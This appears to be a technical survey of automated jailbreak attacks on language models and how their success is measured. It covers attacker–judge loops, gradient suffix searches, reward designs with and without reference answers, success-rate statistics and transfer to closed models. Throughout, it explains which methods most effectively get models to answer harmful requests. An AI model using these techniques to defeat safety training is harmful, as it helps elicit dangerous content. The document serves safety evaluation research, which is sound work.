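# Jailbreak attacks that need no reference answer, and what they mean for testing closed AI models

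## How automated jailbreak attacks work

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand and shared them on social media after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers have since written programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. The share of harmful requests on which such a program succeeds has become the usual measure of how well a model's safeguards work.

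### Why models refuse, and why refusals fail

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a good deal of it objectionable, and at that stage little stops it from answering harmful requests. Its developer then trains it further, using human preferences and feedback from other AI models, to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) classifies this training as a model-level defence because it changes the model itself. System-level defences are added around the model, and the most common are filters that check the user's prompt or the model's response.

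Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some forms of request that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas got on-topic answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from these two causes, and tests whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

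Wei and colleagues also argued that making models bigger would not solve the problem, and later results are consistent with this. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks against ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded on 59% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, 17% with o1-mini, released in 2024, and 62% with Qwen3-235B, a newer model with 235 billion parameters. Size and release date do not explain this spread. *SoK* attributes o1-mini's low rate to OpenAI having trained it to reason about its safety rules before it answers, though this is a hypothesis.

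### The loop

An automated attack proposes a prompt, sends it to the target model (the model under test), scores the result and uses the score to revise the prompt. It repeats these steps until the score is good enough or it has used up its query budget, the number of calls it may make to the target model.

The plainest example is PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built out of three separate models. The attacker is a language model with instructions to write prompts that will get a given harmful request answered. The target model responds. The judge, a classifier or another language model, reads the exchange and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. After a 0, the prompt, the response and the score go back to the attacker, which assesses what to improve and writes a new prompt. The attacker keeps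 the whole history of its attempts, while the target model receives each prompt cold. Written as a formula, the task is to

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } J(P, R) = 1, \text{ where } R \sim T(P).$$

Here P is the prompt, T the target model, R its response and J the judge. The sign ~ means that T samples R at random from many possible responses, as language models normally do, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time.

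Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for up to three rounds, so each request used at most 90 queries. The attack worked for 48 of 100 requests against GPT-4, and each success took 24 queries on average. It worked for 4 requests against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

The attacker can also be an optimisation procedure rather than a language model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to the end of the harmful request. At each of 500 steps, it identifies promising token swaps, tries 512 of them and keeps the one that most raises the probability of an affirmative opening, a compliant first phrase fixed in advance. This takes about 256,000 evaluations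 per request, compared with 90 for PAIR. A judge decides whether the finished prompt worked but takes no part in the search.

Scoring therefore both steers the search and grades the outcome, and a careful study uses separate judges for each. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, steer their attack with one evaluation model and grade it with two others. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that graded an attack with the same metric it had optimised, which makes it easy for an attack to score well by exploiting flaws in the metric.

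### What the attacker can see

The loop runs on whatever the target model gives back, and attacks differ a great deal in how much they need.

White-box access gives an attacker the model's weights, which can be used to compute gradients. These estimate how changing each token in the prompt would change the score. Outsiders have this access only for open models, whose developers publish the weights. Grey-box access returns the response and the probabilities of its tokens. These probabilities can show progress that isn't visible in the text. For example, the chance of a compliant first word may rise from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred while the model keeps returning the same refusal. Black-box access returns only the text.

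Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, chose one attack for each level of access: AutoDAN for white-box, LAA for grey-box and PAIR for black-box. Researchers don't always apply these labels consistently. Park and colleagues class LAA as grey-box because it reads token probabilities, while Xu and colleagues list it as black-box in their overview but elsewhere describe its search as white-box. The information an attack gets from the model is therefore a better guide than its label to whether the attack could run against a closed model.

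A commercial system may return less than the model alone would. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a filter checks the prompt while the model writes its response. The system holds the response back until the filter has decided, and sends a refusal instead if the filter blocks the prompt. The attacker sees no partial text or filter score, so a refusal may not reveal which component produced it. To succeed, a jailbreak must pass the filter and still draw a harmful response from the model.

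### Transfer from open to closed models

An attack that needs gradients cannot run directly on a closed model. The attacker can instead run it on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try the resulting prompts on the closed one. This is called transfer. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) transfers prompts from a single surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to a test set of 46 models.

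In an early test, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on small open models and tried a handful of them on 388 new requests. At least one suffix worked for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4, but for only 2% on Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the surrogates used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that transfer improved over the first half of the search and then declined, as the suffix became more closely fitted to the surrogates.

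Those rates fell in later tests. When Chao and colleagues tested GCG prompts from Vicuna on a later version of GPT-4, 4% succeeded, compared with 27% of PAIR's prompts, which are ordinary readable text. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on newer models. When prompts optimised on the open model Qwen3-8B were tested on OpenAI's o4-mini, GCG's succeeded 2% of the time, PAIR's 19%, and those from the paper's own method 64%. Some attacks therefore still transfer, at least to closed models that are now well behind the newest ones.

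*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers one explanation for the failures, based on estimates of how much weight a model gives to each part of a prompt. The surrogate gave the GCG suffix 63% of the weight, while the target model gave it 35%, too little to distract from the harmful request.

Xu and colleagues measure transfer as the ratio of an attack's success rate on the new model to its success rate on the model where the search took place. An attack can have a high ratio even if it rarely succeeds. DrAttack has the highest ratio of the 13 attacks, 2.6, but only 11% of its transferred prompts succeed. Its prompts succeeded even less often on the source models, some of which were better defended than the models the prompts were transferred to.

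A low transfer rate is also weak evidence of safety. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that when a defended model is tested with prompts carried over from an undefended one, their success rate is only a lower bound on what an attack tailored to the defence could achieve.

### Attack success rate

All these percentages are attack success rates, or ASRs. In the form that Tan and colleagues use,

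$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[J(x_i, y_i) \ge \tau\right].$$

There are N harmful requests. The attack on request x_i ends with a response y_i, which the judge J scores. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise.

Two groups can apply the formula to the same attack and get very different numbers. Zou and colleagues report that GCG, run for 500 steps against Llama-2-7B-Chat, succeeded on 56% of individual requests. The PAIR paper, by Chao and colleagues, reports 2% for the same model and number of steps. The two groups used different requests and different judges.

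The judge matters because it defines success. For the PAIR experiments, Chao and colleagues wanted a judge that would rarely mistake a harmless response for a jailbreak. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier that missed 47% of the jailbreaks human annotators had identified. A more lenient judge would have raised their success rates. The threshold also affects the result, since a response with a score of 0.6 is a success at τ = 0.5 and a failure at τ = 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues found that under simple string-matching judges, the number of tokens generated could shift ASR by up to 30%. They settled on 512 tokens, while the PAIR experiments used 150.

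The number of tries can matter more than any of this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take apart a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method, which varies only the settings for sampling a response, and 31% for GCG. The 89% came from drawing 392 responses per request and keeping the best. GCG got a single response. If each response has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

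$$1 - (1 - p)^K,$$

and with p at 1% and K at 392 that is already 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the sampling very random, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%. Part of that 83% is an artefact, because some of the "harmful" requests ask for things no provider forbids, such as tips for using adult dating apps. It is still a high baseline for any attack that reports its best result out of many.

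Allowing more queries also raises the success rate on recent models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the success rate of Tan and colleagues' attack rose from 14% with 5 queries per request to 31% with up to 40. The 31% figure applies to a test of 100 AdvBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as judge.

The target model's settings also belong on that list. Park and colleagues kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. An ordinary instruction to adopt a conscientious personality raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. But one personality prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

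### The requests, and what counts as an answer

Most studies draw their harmful requests from three public collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to test GCG, has 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve an image and 410 are reserved for final testing. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, some of them taken from the other two collections, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to identify defences that refuse too much.

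The two halves of AdvBench define success differently. For a harmful string, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs exactly that text, so scoring only requires comparing two strings. For an instruction, any reasonable attempt to carry it out counts. Many texts would qualify, and the attacker normally has none of them. GCG gets around this by aiming for an affirmative opening, and Chao and colleagues store one for every harmful request in JailbreakBench, in a field called "target". PAIR has no such text and relies on its judge to decide whether the attack succeeded. This leaves open what the scoring step should compare the response with.

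## What a reference answer is and how attacks use one

A reference answer is a text that an attack fixes before or during its search and towards which it pushes the target model's output. It stands in for something that no attacker can write down: the set of all responses that would fulfil the harmful request. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, state the ideal aim as finding the prompt P that minimises

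$$-\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid P),$$

where Y is that set and p(y | P) is the probability that the target model responds to P with the text y. The logarithm and the minus sign turn a high probability into a low loss, the number that the search tries to reduce. Y contains far too many texts to add up, so attacks replace it with a single text or a handful. They differ in how long that text is, who writes it and when.

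### A fixed opening

The shortest reference answer is the affirmative opening that GCG uses. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a full harmful answer instead, but gave two reasons against it. The target model may assign a higher probability to other acceptable answers than to the one the attacker wrote. They also wanted one suffix to work for many requests, and an answer to one request does not fit the others.

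They therefore fixed only the first phrase, an affirmation that repeats the request. If this opening has H tokens, a₁ to a_H, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(a_i \mid P, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Each term uses the model's probability for the next token of the opening, given the prompt and the opening's earlier tokens. If an opening has ten tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole opening has a probability of about 60% and the loss is 0.51.

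These attacks rely on the assumption that a model which has begun to comply will continue. The target also repeats the request, because if it were only the first word, the search could find a prompt that makes the model ignore the request and tell a joke instead.

Attacks can make a weakly defended model produce a longer fixed text. For example, GCG got Vicuna to produce 88 out of 100 harmful strings from AdvBench word for word.

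### Openings that suit the target model

Models differ in how they begin their answers. Llama-3 usually starts with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues dropped the "Sure" from GCG's target opening for that model, the search reached lower losses and the attack succeeded more often.

AdvPrefix automates this choice. Unaligned models first write several answers to each request, and the program takes the beginnings of these answers as candidate openings. It then rates each candidate in two ways. One rating is how often the target model goes on to give a harmful answer once the opening is already in place, estimated from 25 completions and a judge. The other is how likely the opening is before the search has changed anything. The ratings often conflict, because a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is harder to elicit, so AdvPrefix combines them in a weighted sum.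 The attack can then aim for any opening in the selected set A:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\log \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid P).$$

In the main experiments A holds four openings. The set stays the same throughout the search.

Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, choose the text during the search instead. At the start of each round their attack samples 30 responses from the target model itself, at a setting that makes the sampling very random, and more if none is harmful enough. A scorer rates them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. The first 20 tokens of the best response, r₁ to r₂₀, become the reference answer for that round, and the search spends up to ten steps reducing

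$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log p(r_i \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Then it samples again. As the prompt changes, the model's likely responses change, and the reference answer changes with them.

*From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026), a paper on attacking AI agents, helps to explain why both likelihood and harm matter in this choice. It multiplies the probability of each response by its harmfulness h(y) and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

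$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid P)\, h(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid P)\, h(y')}.$$

In terms of gradients, making the model's responses more harmful on average amounts to making responses drawn from π more likely. A target response chosen only for its likelihood may do little harm, while one chosen only for its harm may be one the model will almost never give. GCG uses the same opening for every model, so π may give it little weight.

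### A full answer from a proxy model

All of these losses require token probabilities, so they cannot be used with black-box access. *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the returned text with a full answer to the same request from a proxy model, a version of Vicuna-7B without safety training.

RL-JACK trains a small neural network, the agent, by reinforcement learning, which means that the agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. At each step the agent picks one of ten ways to rewrite the current prompt, and a helper model carries out the rewrite. The target model responds. An encoder then turns the response u and the proxy's answer û into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

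$$r = \frac{\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(\hat{u})}{\lVert \Phi(u) \rVert \, \lVert \Phi(\hat{u}) \rVert}.$$

Φ is the encoder. The reward is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. A round of training ends after five steps, or sooner if the reward exceeds 0.75, which counts as a successful jailbreak. *xJailbreak* (2025), which reimplements RL-JACK for comparison, describes this similarity as the attack's only training reward.

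Chen and colleagues considered four other rewards. The simplest checks the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Successful prompts are so rare early in training that this reward is nearly always zero, so the agent can't learn which failed attempts were better than others. The cosine is dense, so it also ranks failed attempts. The second reward checks for an affirmative opening, but they had observed that the text after it was often unrelated to the request. A harmfulness classifier can also score a response highly when it is harmful but answers a different question, and it needs labelled training data. They ruled out a language model as judge mainly because of the cost of calling it at every training step.

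Their experiments support the case against using refusal phrases as a reward. When they trained the agent with that reward instead of the cosine, the share of responses without refusal phrases, which the agent was now trained to increase, fell from 90% to 70% on Vicuna-7B and from 63% to 40% on Llama-2-70B. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of a dense score from the benefit of a reference answer, because the two rewards differ in both respects.

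RLbreaker, a second attack from largely the same team, keeps the cosine reward and the unaligned Vicuna-7B. In *When LLM Meets DRL*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) describe the reference answers as a one-time effort, since the proxy has to answer each training request only once. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) still uses this design, testing the cosine as a dense reward and as a sparse one that returns 1 when the cosine is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

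### When a likely opening leads nowhere

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of GCG reaching its goal without jailbreaking the model. Against Gemma 1.1 7B, the search found a suffix that made the affirmative opening more than 60% likely. The model wrote the opening but completed the response harmlessly, in an almost mocking tone.

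The chance of getting a harmful answer that begins with the opening a is a product of two factors:

$$p(a \mid P) \times q(a, P),$$

where q is the chance that the continuation is harmful. GCG's loss measures only the first factor. If q is close to zero, raising the first from 60% to 100% gains almost nothing. Geisler and colleagues, whose own attack scores sampled responses for harm instead, therefore call the affirmative opening an inconsistent objective: a better value of the loss does not necessarily mean a more successful attack. Even a perfect search could end with a prompt that fails.

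Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in 800 responses to GCG attacks, which they labelled by hand. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. The table shows the outcomes of GCG attacks with a 20-token suffix and the original opening, as scored by an automated judge that the researchers developed alongside the labelling. The last column gives the success rate with AdvPrefix's four openings.

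| Target model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Off topic or unrealistic | Success with AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% | 60% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% | 40% |

Attacks using the original opening succeed at similar rates on Llama-2 and Gemma-2 but fail in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refuses, while Gemma-2 hardly ever refuses outright and usually starts with the opening before drifting into something useless. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models to recover after a compliant start, perhaps using the openings that attacks had made popular.

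Better optimisation did not solve the problem. Among the labelled responses, prompts with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens gives the search more ways to reduce the loss, but the success rate with the original opening stayed between 10% and 17% on the three newer models. Zhu and colleagues also skipped the search and wrote the opening directly into the model's response. This eliminated refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's.

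A low ASR doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. Four different openings raised GCG's ASR on Llama-3 from 13% to 54% with the same search method, so the original 13% reflected the opening as much as the model.

The loss can also penalise responses that are already harmful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, found that GCG's loss on Llama-3 stayed well above the range produced by the model's ordinary output, even after a jailbreak had succeeded. The model was already complying in its own words, but the search still optimised for the attacker's wording. They identified two unnecessary requirements: that the response follow a pattern foreign to the model, and that it match every token of the reference answer, including details such as line breaks and bold type.

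Their remedy is to tell the model in the prompt how to begin its answer and to score only the first few tokens. Together, these changes raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 32% to 85%. Specifying the beginning raised it to 51% by itself, while scoring fewer tokens did not help by itself (26%). Yang and colleagues also tried the prompts on seven other models, where the average success rate rose from 18% to 50%. Much of that gain came from weaker models, and the rate on GPT-4 rose from 6% to 14%.

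### How much a better opening repairs

Choosing openings to suit the model helps, but it doesn't make the objective consistent. In the AdvPrefix runs behind the table, 42% of the attacks on Gemma-2 still ended in an off-topic or unrealistic answer. AdvPrefix estimates q before the search begins, using a simple hand-made prompt, and the prompt the search finds may lead to different continuations. Zhu and colleagues also used the same judge to select openings and to grade the attack, which can inflate the result. They report similar relative gains under three other judges, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the improvement.

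The results for Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack are far higher and harder to interpret. Xiu and colleagues report a 100% success rate on each of 40 open models, after an average of about 14 rounds. They set no limit on rounds in that test, so the number of rounds needed is more informative than the success rate. It ranged from fewer than two for some models to 65 for GPT-OSS-20B. In a second test on four models, they limited every attack to 300 steps. Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack succeeded on 99% of requests, compared with 29% for AdvPrefix and 26% for GCG.

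Two features of that comparison favour the new attack. The scorer that decides whether an attack has succeeded rates the same five qualities as the scorer that picks the reference answers, so the attack optimises for nearly the same thing it is judged on. The limit of 300 steps is also tight for the older methods, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave AdvPrefix 1,000. The new attack also adapts its suffix length and search schedule, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the resampled reference answers.

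### What similarity to a proxy misses

Using a full answer from a proxy model avoids the trouble with openings, because the comparison covers the whole response. But it has other problems, two of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the RL-JACK paper.

First, the scale is compressed. A plain refusal already has a cosine of about 0.6 with a harmful reference answer, presumably because both texts concern a request for help with something, so only the range from 0.6 to 0.75 separates a refusal from a success. In their results on Llama-2-7B, the average similarity was 0.60 when a defence blocked every one of PAIR's attempts. It was only 0.71 for RL-JACK without any defence, even though GPT-3.5, acting as judge, found that 67% of those responses addressed the request.

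The second problem is that a response can receive a low score because it answers the harmful request differently from the proxy. This probably happened in the RLbreaker experiments. On the open model Mixtral, the rival attack GPTFUZZER had a higher average similarity to the proxy than RLbreaker, 0.79 to 0.75, but GPT-4 judged only 57% of GPTFUZZER's attacks successful, compared with 100% of RLbreaker's. Chen and colleagues attribute such reversals to valid answers that differ from the reference. Part of the gap may instead arise because RLbreaker keeps trying at test time until GPT-4 approves a response. But AutoDAN, another rival, also had a lower similarity than GPTFUZZER and a higher success rate, at 68%.

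In *PathSeeker*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024) draw two general objections to proxy answers from this weakness. The first is that the reward is highest when the target model repeats what the proxy would say, so a test built on it will tend to overlook harmful behaviour that is particular to the target model. If a large model gives a more capable answer than a 7-billion-parameter proxy would, the reward is no higher and may be lower.

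Their other objection is that if the unsafe behaviours of the two models barely overlap, the attack pushes the target model towards answers it is unlikely to give under any prompt. Lin and colleagues compare this to training a rat in a replica of a maze, which is of little value if the real maze is laid out differently or is much more complex. They expect the mismatch to be worst for strongly aligned models, which are also the ones that most need testing.

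The RL-JACK paper, which appeared before PathSeeker, partly answers this objection. Chen and colleagues grant that a request may have several valid answers but consider it unnecessary to find them all, because the attack uses reference answers only in training. When the trained agent attacks a new request, GPT-3.5 judges whether any response succeeded, so a response can count even if it is unlike anything the proxy would write.

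This reply addresses grading, but it addresses learning less well. During training, the agent learns to prefer rewrites that bring responses closer to the proxy's answers. If another rewrite would have produced a different kind of harmful answer, the agent received little reward for it and has little reason to choose it later, even if the judge is fair. The reply is strongest when the rewrites that produce proxy-like answers also produce other harmful ones. That is plausible for older models that either refuse or comply, but less so when the models' unsafe behaviours differ, which is the case that worries Lin and colleagues.

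Their experiments do not settle the dispute. They left RL-JACK out of their comparison because its code was not public at the time, and they tested no other attack that relies on a proxy. In the RL-JACK paper, Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies: using several reference answers for each request, or finding a faster way to query a judge and using its score as the reward. The second would remove the need for a reference answer.

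## What it means for an attack to need no reference answer

An attack is reference-free if its score depends only on the harmful request and the response the target model returns. When the reward is a judge's score, the attack searches for a prompt whose responses the judge rates as harmful, whatever their wording, rather than one that brings the response closer to a known text.

### The objective

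*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) writes this out formally. Its attack, IHO (Indirect Harmfulness Optimization), trains an attacker model with the help of a judge h, which takes the request b and a response y and returns a score between 0 and 1. The expected harm of a prompt P is the average score of the responses it draws:

$$\mathcal{H}_b(P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid P)}\left[h(b, y)\right] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid P)\, h(b, y).$$

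The attack tries to make this average as large as possible. The formula contains no text y* that the response has to match. Geisler and colleagues point out that the average is the probability that P leads to a harmful response if the judge is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated judge, for example, 30% of the responses scored at 0.3 are harmful.

The judge checks the response against b, not P, because an attack may rewrite its prompt many times and end up asking for something harmless. A full answer to such a prompt is no use to the attacker. *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves b out of its formula and scores the response alone, so a harmful answer to a different question can count as a success.

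Geisler and colleagues average the harm scores of a prompt's possible responses because the average is simple to optimise and easy to interpret, though they note that other statistics are possible. A prompt that draws a fully harmful answer 40% of the time and a harmless one otherwise has the same average as a prompt that always draws a response scoring 0.4, but an attacker with several tries would prefer the first prompt.

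An objective can be stated without mentioning a reference answer and still need one to compute. Chen and colleagues state RL-JACK's goal as maximising M(q, u), a measure of whether the response u answers the question q. But they compute M as the cosine similarity between u and a reference answer from the proxy model. A practical test is whether anyone could still compute the score if every text except the request and the response were deleted. RL-JACK fails this test because its score also requires the proxy model's answer.

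### The affirmative opening as a special case

GCG's objective is the same formula with a very crude judge. Let h(b, y) be 1 if the response begins with the opening a, and 0 otherwise. The other responses then drop out of the sum, leaving p(a | P). Maximizing p(a | P) is the same as minimizing GCG's loss, −log p(a | P).

Geisler and colleagues make the connection through the gradient with respect to the prompt:

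$$\nabla \mathcal{H}_b(P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid P)}\left[h(b, y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid P)\right].$$

In practice, an attack samples a few responses and changes the prompt to make each one more likely in proportion to its score. If the opening a, with a score of 1, is used in place of the sampled responses, the expression reduces to ∇ log p(a | P), which is GCG's gradient apart from the sign. Early in a search, responses sampled from the model would almost never contain the opening and so would give no direction, but GCG has a direction from the first step because it inserts the opening by hand.

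An invented example shows how much the two objectives can differ. Suppose the judge is always right and returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the affirmative opening | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of a harmful answer | 2% | 40% |
| GCG's loss (lower is better) | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| Expected judge score (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.40 |

GCG would keep prompt A, and an attack that maximises the expected score would keep prompt B. Most of B's harmful answers must begin differently, since B produces the opening only 5% of the time.

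This result depends on the judge. If the judge also gives a 1 to every response that starts with the opening, harmful or not, A's expected score is at least 0.60 and B's is at most 0.45, so the attack chooses A again. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) therefore distinguishes the attacker's own scoring function from the true one, which the attacker can't access. Its defence produces harmless responses that the attacker's function scores as successes.

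The expected score is also harder to measure. An attacker with access to token probabilities can compute exactly how likely the model is to produce the opening, but has to estimate the chance of a harmful answer from samples. If the attacker draws ten responses to prompt A, there is an 82% chance that none is harmful, and the prompt then looks no better than one that never works.

### Reference-free and black-box

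Whether an attack is black-box depends on what the target model returns, while whether it is reference-free depends on whether the attacker has to supply a reference answer. All four combinations of these properties exist. They are easy to confuse because an attacker who sees only text can't compute p(a | P).

Geisler and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Wichers and colleagues (2024) that needs white-box access to the target model but no reference answer. It replaces the model's discrete output with a continuous approximation, so gradients can pass from the judge back through the target model to the prompt.

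| | With a reference answer | Without a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | GCG: raises the probability of an affirmative opening | Wichers and colleagues: follow gradients from the judge |
| Black-box | RL-JACK: compares the returned text with a proxy's answer | IHO: has a judge score the returned text |

Even a black-box attack can use an affirmative opening. Chen and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm by Lapid and colleagues that compares the returned text with such an opening followed by a prespecified answer. Some black-box attacks also still use proxy answers. *TrailBlazer* (2026) takes its reference answers from the unaligned Vicuna-7B, as RLbreaker did two years earlier.

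Whether a score is dense or sparse is also separate from whether it needs a reference answer. The sparse reward in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* is a yes-or-no score that depends on a stored answer. IHO's judge returns a continuous score without using a stored answer.

### Similar terms in neighbouring fields

Huang and colleagues borrow the word "untargeted" from research on image classifiers. There, an attacker alters an image x slightly to make a classifier f go wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the two usual goals for the altered image x′:

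$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{(untargeted)}, \qquad f(x') = t \quad \text{(targeted)}.$$

Here y is the image's correct label and t is a wrong label that the attacker has picked. GCG resembles the targeted case, with the opening as t. Reference-free attacks resemble untargeted ones much less closely. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the untargeted goal against the ground-truth label, so the attacker has to know the correct label to move away from it. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers don't use the label and only require the classifier to change its original decision.

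An untargeted image attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, which a single comparison can check. The literal equivalent for a language model would be to count any response except a refusal as a success. That would include the off-topic answers that Gemma-2 gave to most of the GCG attacks in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A reference-free jailbreak therefore needs a judge to check whether the response does what the attacker asked.

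In research on evaluating generated text, "reference-free" has a meaning closer to the one used for attacks. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, distinguish metrics that score an output using the input and a gold-standard text from metrics that use only the input and the output. The second kind has the same form as h(b, y). But the two fields treat texts written by other models differently. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, reserve the word "reference" for a text that can be considered correct, for instance because a person wrote or checked it. They call another model's output a "pseudo-reference" and class measuring similarity to it as a reference-free method. By that standard RL-JACK's reward would be reference-free, but the jailbreak literature uses it as a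 standard example of a reward that needs a reference, because the attack still pushes the target model towards one particular text.

A "reference model" is something else entirely. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, use the term for the base model from which a developer made the safety-trained one. Their attack, ReMiss, treats the ratio of the two models' probabilities as an implicit reward:

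$$r(P, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid P)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid P)}.$$

The reward for a response y is high if further training made y more likely, and low if it made y less likely. ReMiss searches for suffixes that lower the reward of a harmless response relative to a harmful one. It samples the harmless response from the target model but takes the harmful one from a dataset, so it needs a reference answer.

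IHO uses a reference model but no reference answer. The reference model is a frozen copy of the attacker from before training, and it keeps the trained attacker from drifting too far from that starting point. IHO trains the attacker by preference optimisation, which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. The outputs are prompts, and IHO ranks them by how harmful a judge finds the responses to them.

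### Hard cases

Huang and colleagues' attack, UJA, aims to maximise the probability that a judge assigns to the response being unsafe, an objective that contains no reference answer. Because the response is made of discrete tokens, this probability has no gradient with respect to the prompt. UJA therefore works in two stages. It first alters the target model's current response until the judge rates it unsafe, then adjusts the prompt to bring the model's output closer to the altered version, r*.

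That makes r* a reference answer, even though no person or proxy model wrote it. UJA builds this answer itself and needs none from outside. Xiu and colleagues' Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack also builds its own reference answers, but it takes them from openings that the target model has actually produced. This difference may matter because r* comes from optimising against the judge, and the target model may never write anything like it. UJA includes a penalty to keep r* close to the original response. Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two stages solves the original problem, but the proof treats prompts and responses as continuous quantities and assumes that both stages reach their optimum.

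The UJA paper calls its method the first gradient-based untargeted jailbreak attack. Wichers and colleagues had already used gradients from a judge, so the claim holds only if their method doesn't count as an untargeted jailbreak attack for some other reason.

REINFORCE, the attack by Geisler and colleagues, raises the opposite difficulty, because its objective needs no reference answer but its default way of estimating that objective uses one. The attack tries to maximize the expected judge score, but at first nearly all of the target model's own responses are refusals. By default, the attack adds an affirmative opening, called the seed, to the responses from which it estimates the gradient. The seed is fixed in advance and given weight in the estimate even though the target model did not produce it.

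How much this matters depends on whether the search keeps following the seed. In one run that Geisler and colleagues traced on Llama 3 8B, a random sample was harmful by step 7, and the model's most likely response was harmful by step 17. The seed became more likely up to that point and less likely afterwards, so it helped start the search, which then moved away from it. But this is only one run, and they also found that the attack benefits from a sensible choice of seed.

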